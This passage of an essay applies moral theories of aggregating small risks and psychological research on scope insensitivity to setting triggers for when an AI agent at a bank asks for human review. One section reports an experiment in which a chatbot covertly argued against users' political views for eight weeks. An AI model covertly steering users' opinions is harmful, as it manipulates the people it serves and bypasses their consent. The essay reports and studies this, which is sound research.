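The routine risks that *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* deals with are also less uniform than those in Frick's Vaccine 2, where everyone faces an equal gamble. At a bank, for example, a payment error would hurt a customer with almost no savings more than a customer with plenty. A flat trigger would have to be set for the most exposed customer, and a larger group is more likely to include somebody very exposed. So even on the ex ante view, a company that doesn't know its customers' circumstances has some reason to be more careful as N grows.

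### Judging by outcomes

On the ex post view, we should judge a choice by the harms people end up suffering, even if nobody can say beforehand who will suffer them. With Vaccine 2, it is practically certain that at least one child will die. That child will lose far more than the use of a leg, so someone who compares only the strongest complaints will choose Vaccine 1.

Suppose the car's regulator never adds up harms, and instead multiplies the worst harm to any one person by the chance that somebody suffers it. The chance of at least one death a year is about 1% with 1,000 cars, 63% with 100,000 and more than 99.99% with a million. The weight given to the risk therefore rises almost in proportion to sales at first and then levels off. This is a smooth sublinear rule, which none of the views about known victims produced. Oddly, though, ten million cars would count for no more than a million,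 despite causing 100 deaths a year instead of ten. Most ex post theorists would avoid this by giving priority to the larger number of equally serious harms.

The curve also depends on the faults being independent. If every car has the same flaw, with a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing all the owners in a given year, the chance that anybody dies is the same however many cars there are, so the regulator's rule would be flat. It would give ten million cars with a shared flaw much less weight than ten million with separate faults, although the expected number of deaths is the same and the worst year with a shared flaw would be vastly worse.

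A common objection to the ex post view is that it would forbid useful public programmes. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, considers a vaccine for 100 million children against a serious disease that doesn't kill. Each child runs a one-in-a-million risk of dying from the vaccine, so about 100 would die. Vaccination may be in every child's interest beforehand, but the ex post view seems to rule it out. A defender can reply that the vaccine turned out to be against the interests of the children it killed, and that this matters more than what anyone believed earlier. A defender can also reply that people who expect to gain would withdraw their claims. Francis doesn't regard the objection as decisive.

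### When someone could look up the names

Rüger criticizes the ex ante view using a slightly changed version of Vaccine 3. Doctors have tested all the children and found exactly 1,000 whom the vaccine won't help, but a computer failure has erased the names. Each child now has a 0.1% chance of being one of the 1,000, just as with Vaccine 2, so an ex ante theorist has to allow the vaccine. Rüger thinks losing a list of names can't make this much difference.

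In a second case, a villain has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. Someone must decide whether the villain shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, leaving each of those hostages with a minor but permanent disfigurement. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, a contractualist will protect her.

Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. If full health is worth 10 and life with the disfigurement 9.5, each hostage can expect 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the heavy boxes. All 26 would prefer the first, so an ex ante theorist must let one person die to spare 25 people a minor injury. Rüger considers this the kind of aggregation that contractualists wanted to avoid. N can therefore matter on the ex ante view. With these values, the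 hostages prefer that he shoot at the ordinary box only if more than 20 people are in heavy boxes, because each extra hostage lowers everyone's chance of being the one who dies.

An AI agent is often like the doctors who lost the list, except that it can get the list back. If a fault affects only accounts with a certain setting, one database query will identify them. According to Rüger, Frick permits a vaccine whose victims doctors could identify only through a very expensive test, reasoning that there are limits to what people must spend on finding out. A bank that could run the query in seconds doesn't have that excuse. It should identify the affected customers before deciding whether to ask for a review.

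Steuwer goes further in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (2021) and would discount claims only for objective risk, which exists in the world itself, and not for risk that reflects only people's ignorance. Many software faults are fully determined by the code and the data, so on Steuwer's view the customers they will hit would have undiscounted claims even if nobody had identified them. Rüger doubts that objective chances exist and thinks a moral theory is less attractive if it depends on them.

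### Many small risks against a few certain deaths

Francis accepts limited aggregation and asks how to apply it to risk. In the central example, a rescuer can either save 100 Texans who would otherwise certainly die or remove a one-in-10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will all die. Removing the risk would save 800 lives on average.

The usual ex ante and ex post views both favour the Texans. On the ex ante view, each New Yorker has only a tiny claim. On many versions of the ex post view, all the New Yorkers' claims are small because it is unlikely that any of them will die. Francis argues that both are wrong:

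1. Suppose instead that a lottery will certainly kill 800 of the eight million New Yorkers, chosen at random, and the alternative is to save one Californian, Ted. The rescuer should save the 800.
2. Each New Yorker in the lottery faces only a one-in-10,000 risk. So a claim against a small risk of death must be able to count against a certain death.
3. Whether a person's claim counts can't depend on how many other people have the same claim, or on whether the rescuer can satisfy their claims too. Otherwise the claims of a group would be doing the work, and the point of limited aggregation was to compare people one at a time.
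4. So each New Yorker's claim still counts when the risks come together in one disaster that kills everybody or nobody.
5. There are enough of these claims to outweigh the Texans' claims, so the rescuer should protect the New Yorkers.

But small risks of death can't always take priority over minor harms. For example, it is fine to drive someone with a broken finger to hospital, even though the drive puts pedestrians at a tiny risk of death. Francis accounts for this by separating three things that philosophers had treated as one "strength": how much a claim adds to the total, how hard it is to justify ignoring it, and how far it justifies ignoring other people's claims. The second depends on the full size of the possible harm, while the other two depend on the expected loss.

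As before, a claim against certain death has a strength of 1,000, and the cutoff is one-tenth. A claim against a one-in-10,000 risk of death then adds 0.1 to the total. Its strength is 1,000 when the question is whether to ignore it, so it still counts when weighed against a certain death. Its strength is only 0.1 when the question is whether it makes somebody else's claim irrelevant, so it can't rule out a claim against a broken finger. The New Yorkers' claims add up to 800,000 and the Texans' to 100,000.

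Francis also argues against the ex post view with a lottery of 100 million tickets, one of which will kill its holder. A rescuer can either stop the draw or save 99 million other people from broken fingers. If Ted holds 99 million tickets, he is almost certain to die, and the broken fingers shouldn't count. If Bill holds one ticket and nobody else has any, his risk is negligible and the fingers should count. If 99 million people hold one ticket each, an ex post theorist treats the case like Ted's, because somebody will almost certainly die. But each of them faces the same risk as Bill, so the fingers have stopped counting only because there are more ticket holders, which step 3 rules out.

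Michael Otsuka replies that whoever holds the fatal ticket is a real person with a strong claim, even if nobody yet knows who it is. Francis answers that none of the 99 million people individually faces a 99% risk. I find this convincing for a truly random draw, but weaker when the victim is already determined and merely unknown, as with many software faults. Francis replies that a claim whose strength depends on an unknown fact can't usefully guide someone who must decide without knowing that fact. But an agent can often find it out.

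### Taking the same small risk again and again

Francis's view has a drawback. Suppose a rescuer can either save one randomly chosen Californian from death or spare everyone in Texas a migraine. On Francis's view, each Californian's risk is tiny, so the migraines count, and if there are enough of them, the rescuer should prevent them instead of the death. Joe Horton thinks it would be bizarre to put a named person's life above any number of migraines but not do the same for someone chosen at random.

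Horton also argues that limited aggregation goes wrong over a series of decisions. In an invented example, a drum has a million slots, all safe at first. Each press of a button spares a different stranger a headache and makes one more slot deadly for Bill. After the last press, the drum spins once.

1. One press adds a one-in-a-million risk to Bill's life and prevents a headache. That seems acceptable, just as it is acceptable to drive to a pharmacy for aspirin.
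2. Every later press adds the same risk and prevents another headache, so it seems acceptable too.
3. After a million presses, Bill is certain to die and a million people have avoided a headache.
4. Limited aggregation forbids exactly this exchange when it comes as a single choice.

Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that risk isn't the source of the problem. The drum example supports this, because if each press instead shortened Bill's life by a minute, 20 million presses would shorten it by 38 years. Wu argues that Horton's challenge depends on principles about how choices at different times should fit together, and that limited aggregationists should reject those principles. The principles clash with other common intuitions, such as those about people's freedom to favour their own interests and about circular preferences.

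This may save the theory, but someone still has to stop pressing. A person who can foresee all million presses can judge the whole series by Bill's prospects and refuse to start. An agent that handles requests one at a time can't do this unless it keeps a record. A company could protect people like Bill, however small each step is, by giving each customer a risk budget. It would add up the risks that successive actions impose on the same person and send the next action to a human once the total passes a limit.

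It doesn't help if each press endangers a different person, because nobody's risk accumulates. Francis defends the ex ante verdict in this case with the example of in-flight entertainment systems. Making them causes air pollution, which by one estimate killed about 3.3 million people in 2015. If deaths are proportional to economic activity, these systems cause between 100 and 330 deaths a year. Few people think it obvious that airlines should therefore stop showing films. Many more would want to stop production if it leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy.

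The estimate is rough, as Francis says, and the example shows only that people react differently to the two cases. They may fail to picture the deaths from pollution. Someone who thinks it is a mistake to react differently can use the same example to argue for full aggregation, under which the films might be worth the deaths in both cases.

### Harms too small to notice

An agent's change may also affect every customer for certain, but so slightly that nobody notices, for example by adding a tenth of a second to each payment. Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) tests whether such effects can make an act wrong:

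1. In the past, each of 1,000 torturers had one victim and turned a switch on that victim's machine 1,000 times. No single turn made a difference that the victim could feel, but together the turns caused severe pain.
2. The torturers now use a new method. Each of them presses a button once, which turns the switch once on all 1,000 machines.
3. Every machine still gets 1,000 turns, so every victim suffers as much as before.
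4. However, no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.
5. If effects that nobody can notice never make an act wrong, then none of the "harmless torturers" acts wrongly because of what he does to the victims.

Parfit thinks this conclusion is plainly false and offers two explanations of what the torturers do wrong. The first is that a pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing. If 1,000 turns cause one person severe pain, each turn contributes a thousandth of it on average, so a torturer who gives one turn to each of 1,000 people causes as much pain in total as one who gives all 1,000 turns to a single person. The second is that the torturers together cause severe pain, and it can be wrong to take part in this even if none of them individually harms anybody.

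Another case distinguishes between the two explanations. One morning only one torturer comes to work, and the victims are already in considerable pain from natural causes. He presses the button once. He is acting alone, so anyone who thinks he acts wrongly because of his effect on the victims has to accept that an unnoticeable effect can be a harm.

Critics of that idea say that a pain is only as bad as it feels, so if the victim can't tell two pains apart, neither is worse. But then a victim could go from mild discomfort to agony through a series of steps, none of which makes things worse. Shelly Kagan tries to avoid this result in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). If someone asks the victim after every turn whether it hurts more than it did at the start, the answer is "no" at first and "yes" at the end, so it must change at some turn. A torturer doesn't know which turn that will be, so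 each turn has a small chance of causing a noticeable harm. Julia Nefsky replied that a victim's answer can change without any change in how the pain feels, and that "more painful" may be too vague to have a sharp boundary.

If Kagan is right, tiny harms are actually small risks, and everything above about small risks applies to them. The dispute matters less for losses of money and time. A bank that takes a penny from each of a million customers has taken £10,000, even if none of them notices. For effects like these, Parfit's first explanation leads directly to a linear rule.

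The second explanation matters when many agents act at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each run an agent that imperceptibly slows the same public booking website, and together the agents make it unusable. Each company could count everyone its own agent affects and still find nothing worth reviewing. Only the website's operator or a regulator could set a trigger based on the combined slowdown.

### An experiment with a very small effect

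Few studies measure an effect that is this small for each person but could reach very many people. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

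Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The covert effect could easily be zero. If the groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a margin of error of roughly 0.085 standard deviations either way, more than twice the effect. Accounting for people's earlier opinions would narrow this margin, but probably not enough to rule out zero. The effect of the open conversation is far larger than this margin. People may also seldom discuss any one economic policy with a chatbot, so the covert result measures the influence of ordinary use more than how persuasive a hidden argument is to someone who reads it.

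If the estimate of 1 point is right and a company gives the covert chatbot to 100 million people, about a million more of them would answer the policy question differently. An open conversation would need fewer than five million participants to change as many answers. These shifts wouldn't necessarily change the result of a vote, because the chatbot in the experiment argued against whatever each person already believed. In an evenly divided country, the shifts would largely cancel out. But a company that pushed everybody in one direction could decide a close referendum, and the harm would then depend on the margin as well as on the number of people affected.

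An average of 1 point can also arise in two very different ways. One person in 100 may have changed sides while the rest didn't move, or almost everybody may have moved slightly and a few near the middle crossed the line. The first is a small risk of a large effect on each person, while the second is mostly a tiny effect on everyone. A full aggregationist may not care which happened, but for a limited aggregationist the difference can determine whether the effect counts at all.

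### What an agent should do

Suppose a change to a bank's payment system gives each customer a one-in-10,000 risk of a late fee. With the bank's earlier figures for the fee and the review, each customer's expected loss is 0.01, so under a linear rule a review is worth its cost if the change affects more than 200 customers.

A limited aggregationist who judges ex ante could reach a very different answer. If the reviewer's time counts as a claim of strength 1 and the cutoff is one tenth, an expected loss of 0.01 is too small to count. The agent should then never ask for a review, even if the change affects a million customers and about 100 of them will have to pay the fee. On Francis's view, the claims count because the possible loss is 100, and the threshold is again 200 customers. So limited and full aggregationists would set the same trigger, as found earlier, only if the severity test uses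 the size of the possible harm before any discount for probability. A company that uses a severity test should design it that way.

The views also disagree about which case a busy reviewer should see first. Suppose one case is a change to a million accounts that gives each customer a one-in-10,000 risk of losing their home. The other is a frozen account whose owner will certainly lose her home without a review. On average, 100 customers would lose their homes because of the account change, whether through separate errors or through one shared fault that affects everybody or nobody.

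| View | Separate errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Million-account change first | Million-account change first |
| Limited aggregation, ex ante | Frozen account first | Frozen account first |
| Limited aggregation, common ex post version | Million-account change first | Frozen account first |
| Francis | Million-account change first | Million-account change first |

Software tends to produce shared faults because the same code runs on every account. This is a serious problem for the common ex post version, which gives the million customers the least protection in the situation a bank is most likely to face. Francis's view and full aggregation both avoid this problem and make the trigger linear in N for a given risk per person.

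The two views disagree when the harm itself is tiny. If a change is certain to make each of a million customers lose 0.001, a full aggregationist counts a loss of 1,000 and asks for a review. On Francis's view, these losses have no weight against the reviewer's time, because even the worst outcome for any customer is trivial. If an agent reports only the average loss per customer, its operator can't tell whether this is the situation, because an average of 0.001 could also come from each customer having a one-in-a-billion chance of losing a home. The agent should also report the number of people affected, the worst plausible loss to one person, and the chance of that loss.

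## The oil-pond birds and other tests of how people respond to numbers

People often react as if each extra victim matters a little less than the one before, though few moral views support this. In experiments since the early 1990s, researchers have asked people how much they would pay to prevent a harm, how useful a rescue would be and how severely a wrongdoer should be punished. People's answers usually changed far less than the number of victims did, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. A manager who sets an oversight trigger by imagining how bad a mistake would feel if it affected 100 customers, and then 100,000, may build the same insensitivity into the trigger without noticing.

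### What people would pay to save birds

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska. Exxon expected the authorities to claim compensation for the damage to nature, including the loss to people who would never go there. Economists estimate that loss by contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay to prevent the damage. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports an Exxon-funded test of the method.

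Their questionnaire described ponds of waste oil in the southwestern United States where migrating waterfowl land and die. New regulations would require wire-net covers over the ponds, and households would pay through higher prices. In one version the covers would prevent 2,000 bird deaths a year, in another 20,000 and in a third 200,000. The researchers recruited 1,205 adults at two shopping malls in Georgia and gave each one version at random.

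| Birds saved per year | Answers analysed | Average payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 |

These figures leave out 350 people, most of whom gave no amount or wrote zero in protest at the scheme. The spread of the answers suggests a margin of error of about $29 either way on the $8 gap between the smallest and largest versions, so the true increase could be as large as $37. A square-root rule would have predicted an increase of $720, from $80 to $800.

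Exxon stood to gain from this result, because it made such surveys look worthless in court. Desvousges wrote in 2010 that he had expected the survey to pass an easy test and was surprised when it failed. The same team's second experiment also failed, with people offering slightly more for a programme that dealt only with small oil spills than for one that dealt with all spills. The wording of the question mattered far more than the size of the problem. Asked yes or no whether they would pay $1,000, 34% of people agreed, but only 3% of those who chose their own figure went that high.

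### The same number of lives in a larger camp

In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) kept the number of lives saved constant and varied the number of people in danger. Their first study asked 54 students to act as officials of a small country. Two of the programmes the students considered would each save 4,500 lives by bringing clean water to Rwandan refugees with cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000.

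The students first compared each camp separately with a roads programme and a jobs programme, on a scale from −6 to +6 on which positive numbers favoured the refugees. The small camp scored 0.45 on average and the large camp −0.20. When the researchers then asked directly which camp was the better place to save lives, 44% of the students chose the small camp, 42% had no preference and 14% chose the large one.

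A second study, with 162 students, tested whether people had a sensible reason to prefer the small camp. They might fear that a little water in a huge, desperate camp would start a riot, or that the people it saved would soon catch cholera again. A plane with purification equipment would keep about 1,500 people alive each day in any of the camps, but some camps already had most of the clean water they needed and others had almost none. If the students feared riots or reinfection, they should have marked down the large camps with almost no water most heavily, but they marked down both kinds of large camp by about the same amount. On a scale from 0 to 8, their average rating of the plane's benefit was 6.46 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They chose to send the plane in 93% of the cases involving small camps and 59% of those involving large ones.

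In the third study, 165 students said how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. The treatments were for diseases that killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year. About 65% of the students demanded more from treatments for the deadlier diseases, and their median answers were 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000 lives. Another 28% gave the same number for all three diseases, and their median was 100 lives.

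The same students then saw, side by side, three treatments that would save 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 lives. The treatment that saved the most lives would prevent the smallest share of deaths from its disease. Most students now ranked the treatments by lives saved, and only about 16% ranked them by share. Many people who judge by proportion when they see one case at a time therefore seem to reject that standard when they can compare cases.

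### How quickly the curve flattens

None of the three studies directly measures a scaling rule, because the number of lives saved was either fixed or supplied by the students. A newer experiment comes closer. In *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026) asked 25 people, nearly all British, to imagine being a government minister with up to £100,000 to spend on each of 12 flood projects. Each project would save a stated number of people, from one to more than 10,000.

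Participants allocated an average of £13,175 for a single British life, but about £7 per person for 10,812 British lives. Multiplying each per-person average by the number of lives gives the total for each project, which can be compared with some of the scaling rules.

| British lives saved | Average total | Weight relative to one life | 1 + ln N | √N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £13,175 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
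| 5 | about £14,900 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 32 | about £23,100 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| 10,812 | about £76,100 | 5.8 | 10.3 | 104 |

The budget limit explains some of the flatness in the last row, where nobody could spend more than about £9 per person. It can't explain the second row, because five lives at the single-life rate would have cost about £66,000, well within the budget. Participants still spent only 13% more on five people than on one.

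The same people also read short headlines about real people in danger while in a brain scanner. Their brain responses to possible losses of money grew with the size of the loss. Their responses to danger at home shrank as the number of people in danger grew, while their responses to danger abroad rose at first and then fell. The study had 25 participants, so these results are suggestive at best, and a weaker brain response doesn't necessarily mean that someone cares less.

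Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people judged the size of wars by their death tolls. Perceived size grew as the number of deaths raised to the power 0.32. According to the manuscript, a war with nine times the deaths seems about three times as large, but an exponent of 0.32 makes it only about twice as large. Showing people the same tolls as deaths per day raised the exponent to 0.99, which is almost exactly linear, and so nearly removed the bias.

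One theory explains both the flattening and why it varies. Christopher Olivola describes it in the British Academy Review (2010), drawing on work he published with Namika Sagara in 2009. They propose that people react to a death toll according to its rank among the tolls they remember, rather than on a fixed scale. Suppose someone remembers 100 deadly events, of which 70 killed fewer than 10 people, 25 killed between 10 and 999, and five killed 1,000 or more. A toll of 10 then ranks above 70 of those events and a toll of 1,000 ranks above 95, a rise of 25 places. No further increase can raise the rank by more than five places.

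To estimate which death tolls people remember, Olivola and Sagara looked at real disasters and at how often different tolls appear on the internet, as Moat et al. (2016) explain. Small tolls are far more common than large ones, so the theory predicts that people will be sensitive to differences between small tolls and fairly insensitive to differences between large ones. It also predicts that people who often hear about mass deaths will distinguish better between large tolls. Surveys in four countries fit this prediction. As tolls rose, sensitivity fell faster in Japan and the United States than in India and Indonesia, where large disasters are more common. The four countries differ in many other ways, so this is only modest support.

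### More victims and a milder sentence

In one of the experiments that Loran Nordgren and Mary-Hunter McDonnell reported in 2011, 60 people read about a financial adviser who had betrayed his clients, then said how serious the crime was and how long he should spend in prison. Those who read about 30 victims thought the crime less serious than those who read about three. They also pictured the victims less clearly, listing about three fewer traits when asked to describe a typical one. Cognition and Culture's *The scope-severity paradox* summarises the experiment.

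The researchers then looked at 136 American jury verdicts from 2000 to 2009 against companies that had exposed people to asbestos, lead paint or toxic mould. Juries awarded lower punitive damages when more people had suffered. TUC's *Multiple killers face lower penalties* reports the journalist Ben Goldacre's less psychological explanation that firms harming many people tend to be larger and can afford better lawyers. The verdicts alone can't separate the two explanations.

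The laboratory experiments compared only two or three victims with 20 or 30, as Brent Strickland notes in a comment published by Cognition and Culture. Most people can picture three individuals but not 30, so the drop in punishment may happen once, at that boundary. These comparisons don't imply that 3,000 victims would bring a milder sentence than 300. When the researchers made individual victims easier to identify, the drop disappeared, but people still didn't punish the adviser more for harming more clients.

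### Why reactions change so little

Nordgren and McDonnell's explanation is that people picture a single victim and react to that image. A bigger number adds nothing to the image and may blur it. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* similarly describes emotion as something like a switch that images and stories turn on and numbers barely affect.

If this is right, a named victim should attract more help than an anonymous one. In the newest evidence, from 2024, Maier and colleagues repeated a well-known 2007 experiment on donations and found no effect, according to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports two earlier studies in which appeals about one person and about many people did equally well. Across 41 studies, the average correlation between identifying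 a victim and helping is 0.05, and the effect appears mainly with a single victim, typically a photographed child in poverty. An effect this small could hardly explain why people value 200,000 birds about as much as 2,000.

The second explanation is that people respond to the share of a problem that they can solve. Jenni and Loewenstein tested four possible reasons why people do more for identified victims, and the most important was that a rescuer can usually save a large proportion of them. The refugee camps fit this explanation well, since the plane met 45% of the need for clean water in a small camp and 2% in a large one. Pooled research on group size also supports it, because people's sense of how much difference their help makes accounts for more of the effect than empathy does.

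Proportional thinking could also explain the bird results. The economist Michael Hanemann, a defender of contingent valuation, pointed out in 1994 that the questionnaire had described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. Anyone who focused on those phrases would have seen three tiny shares. Proportional thinking explains the flood-project results less easily, because participants read how many people each project would save but not how many would remain in danger.

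A third explanation is that people suppress their feelings about large tragedies in advance, to protect themselves from distress and expense. Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne tested this in 2011 with 120 participants who read about either one child or eight children in Darfur. Only participants who expected to be asked for money felt less compassion for eight children than for one. Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues (2022), in *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,177 people and the same materials. Participants felt somewhat more compassion for eight children whether or not they expected a request. Mood also fell further among those who saw eight children, the opposite of what successful suppression would produce.

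So the evidence that people care less about a group than about one person is weak, but it still supports the claim that they don't care eight times as much about eight people as about one. In the larger experiment, the number of children had no statistically clear effect on how much of an imaginary $25 people would donate, though the small budget limited how large an effect could be.

People also respond to numbers more when they see several cases together, as the three medical treatments suggested. Meier's *Compassion for all* found the same on GoFundMe, a crowdfunding site that displays many appeals on one page, where appeals that seemed to help more people raised more money. Appeals for larger groups may differ in other ways, and Meier could adjust only for their category and description.

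### The survey economists' reply

Economists who use contingent valuation have never accepted the bird study's result as typical. Richard Carson, who worked on Alaska's survey of the Exxon Valdez damage, argues that most well-run studies find that people will pay more to prevent greater damage, and that failures to find this usually come from vague questions or cheap methods. The bird study is clearly open to this criticism, because people filled in its form at a shopping mall in 10 to 12 minutes.

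The dispute changed how researchers run surveys. In 1993, an expert panel convened by an American government agency said that such surveys should have to pass a scope test, in which separate groups value different amounts of damage and the larger amount must get the higher value. Kevin Boyle, one of the economists on the Exxon project, wrote in a 2010 foreword to the study by Desvousges and colleagues that sensitivity to scope was still hard to show. He thought the test was harsh because each person sees only one amount, whereas shoppers see alternatives side by side. Surveys that let people choose between several amounts tend to find more sensitivity.

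Carson's reply is a good reason not to treat people as blind to numbers, but it helps less with choosing a scaling rule. To pass a scope test, answers only have to rise by more than chance would explain. If people had offered $80 for 2,000 birds and $120 for 200,000, a large enough survey would have passed, even though the offer rose by only 50% for 100 times as many birds.

Other economists say a flattening curve is reasonable. Someone who has already paid to save 2,000 ducks may not want to pay as much for the next 2,000, just as a second umbrella is worth less than the first. Budgets also limit the amounts, since few households that offer $80 could offer $8,000. On this view, people in the bird survey placed little value on saving more ducks after the first 2,000.

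The adding-up test, which the economist Peter Diamond proposed in the 1990s, can check whether declining interest in extra birds explains why people offer little more for many more of them. One group says what it would pay for the whole programme, another what it would pay for the first part, and a third what it would pay for the rest if the first part were already in place and paid for. The amounts for the two parts should add up to the amount for the whole, however fast the value of extra birds declines. If people offer $80 for 2,000 birds and $88 for 200,000, those who already have the first 2,000 should offer about $8 for the other 198,000. If they offered another $80, the parts would total $160 instead of $88. A habit of offering the same sum to any good cause could explain that difference, but declining interest couldn't.

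Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train later ran such a test on a survey about the quality of rivers and lakes, and the values for the parts added up to far more than the value for the whole. One failure doesn't discredit the method, but it shows that survey answers can change with scope and still be inconsistent.

The argument from declining value also applies poorly to harm. People may value each additional duck saved less than the one before, but the last customer to pay a late fee loses as much as the first. Willingness to pay measures what an outcome is worth to the person paying, while the stakes of an AI agent's mistake depend mostly on the harm to the people it affects.

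### Does the bias discredit the transmitter verdict?

Some philosophers use scope insensitivity against the verdict that the television station should rescue Jones however many people are watching. Michael Huemer argues in *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) that people can't intuitively tell very large numbers apart and underrate how small amounts accumulate. John Broome, in *Weighing Lives* (2004), also distrusts intuitions about very large numbers. The argument goes roughly like this:

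1. People reach the verdict by imagining the man on one side and the crowd on the other.
2. What they feel about a crowd hardly changes as it grows from thousands to millions.
3. They would therefore favour the man even if the viewers' losses really did add up to something worse.
4. So the verdict is poor evidence that such losses don't add up.

Alastair Norcross supports the same conclusion with the example of speed limits. Lower limits would save lives, but most people accept the present ones because they are convenient for millions of drivers. People seem willing to accept a few deaths in exchange for many small benefits, as long as nobody presents the choice in those terms.

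The natural reply is that the verdict depends on how severe each harm is. Many people think enough cases of paralysis could outweigh a death, but that no number of headaches could. They are equally bad at imagining a million people in both cases, so a failure to grasp numbers can't explain the difference. Someone who says "no number of headaches" also doesn't appear to be estimating a total. They may be applying Steuwer's test for two people, under which nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

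The first half of this reply is weaker than it looks. Suppose someone adds up all harms but feels N victims as N to the power 0.32, the exponent from the war experiment. Suppose also that paralysis is half as bad as death and a headache a thousandth as bad. Nine cases of paralysis would then feel worse than one death, but it would take about 2.4 billion headaches to feel worse. This person would look like a limited aggregationist, but only because they multiply badly. The appeal to a principle between two people still holds, since it involves no large numbers, but the two sides disagree about whether that principle applies when there are a million headaches.

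Common methods for setting health care priorities can favour curing a great many minor ailments over saving a life. In *Balancing small against large burdens* (2018), Alex Voorhoeve finds some evidence that a sizeable share of the public disagrees and would save the life however many minor ailments went uncured. He considers one explanation that would debunk this opinion and another that would vindicate it, and suggests that better surveys and moral argument could help to decide between them. Public support shows that philosophers aren't the only people who reach the transmitter verdict, but it doesn't show that the verdict is right, because a bias can also be widely shared.

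Such a survey could follow the war experiment and present the numbers in a form that nearly removes the bias, such as a rate per day. If people kept the verdict, the debunking explanation would look much less likely. If many changed their minds, limited aggregationists would have to rely more on their arguments and less on the example.

The debunking argument doesn't prove that harms always add up, either. The chain argument for full aggregation also ends with crowds too large to picture, and its defenders have to trust that a step that seems right for one person against ten is still right for 10 million against 100 million. For a bank, the dispute matters mainly when reviewers are scarce.

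### Reviewers who go by feel

A bank that set its trigger by intuition would probably review too few bulk changes. If its manager reacted to numbers as the participants in the flood experiment did, a change to about 10,000 accounts would seem roughly six times as serious as a change to one. With the bank's earlier figures, the manager would ask for a review of the larger change only if the chance of a mistake were above about one in 290. If the chance were one in 1,000, the change would go through unchecked. Such a change would cost customers 1,000 in total on average, and a review that costs 1 would save half of that.

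None of these experiments tested professional reviewers, who may have training, records and time to calculate. But several suggest how to make the task easier. People can judge one customer's loss fairly well, so the bank can ask its staff how bad the mistake would be for one customer and leave the multiplication to software. In a similar technique called unit asking, some charities ask donors what they would give to help one person before asking what they would give to help the whole group.

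Approval screens should also show the number of customers affected before any percentage. "0.5% of accounts" sounds minor, but at a bank with 10 million accounts it means 50,000 people. Expressed as a percentage, a fault that hit 4,500 customers would look like a disaster at a bank with 11,000 accounts but might look negligible at one with 250,000. Showing several pending changes together should also help, since the students who compared three treatments at once mostly judged them by lives saved.

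If Olivola and Sagara are right, reviewers also judge numbers against the ones they usually see. Someone who approves changes to a million accounts every day will find a change to 5,000 unremarkable, while a colleague who handles single accounts will find it alarming. The bank would then get its least cautious reviews from the people who handle its largest changes. A written threshold, set before the requests arrive, doesn't shift with a reviewer's experience.

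Feelings can also distort how a company responds to a mistake. If it decides how much to tighten a trigger by how angry its staff are about the last incident, it may react more strongly to three ruined customers whose names everyone knows than to 30,000 who appear only as a total. It would do better to record how many people were harmed and how much each lost, and to recalculate the trigger from those figures.

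## How language models weigh numbers of people

An AI agent that decides when to ask a human must judge how serious a mistake would be. Unless its operator supplies a formula, the agent relies on the response to numbers of people that it learned in training. It learned much of this response from text by people whose own reactions barely change between thousands and millions. Researchers have measured the response by having models choose between outcomes, rate them, or decide moral dilemmas. The results differ widely, and much of the difference comes from how the researchers asked.

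### From forced choices to a curve

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The prompt asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The method turns these answers into exchange rates between lives:

1. The researchers put each pair to the model in both orders, usually ten times, and record how often it chooses each outcome.
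2. They give every outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, and adjust these until they match the choices. The chance of choosing x over y is Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)), where Φ turns a gap of zero into 50% and a large gap into nearly 100%.
3. For outcomes that differ only in quantity, such as the number of people saved from one country, they fit the curve U(N) = a ln N + b.
4. They set the curves for two groups equal and solve for the quantities. For GPT-4o, saving about 10 people in the United States matched saving one in Japan.

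On a logarithmic curve, going from 10 people to 100 adds as much utility as going from one to 10. An agent that used such a curve as its scaling rule would let through many bulk changes that it would send for review under a linear rule.

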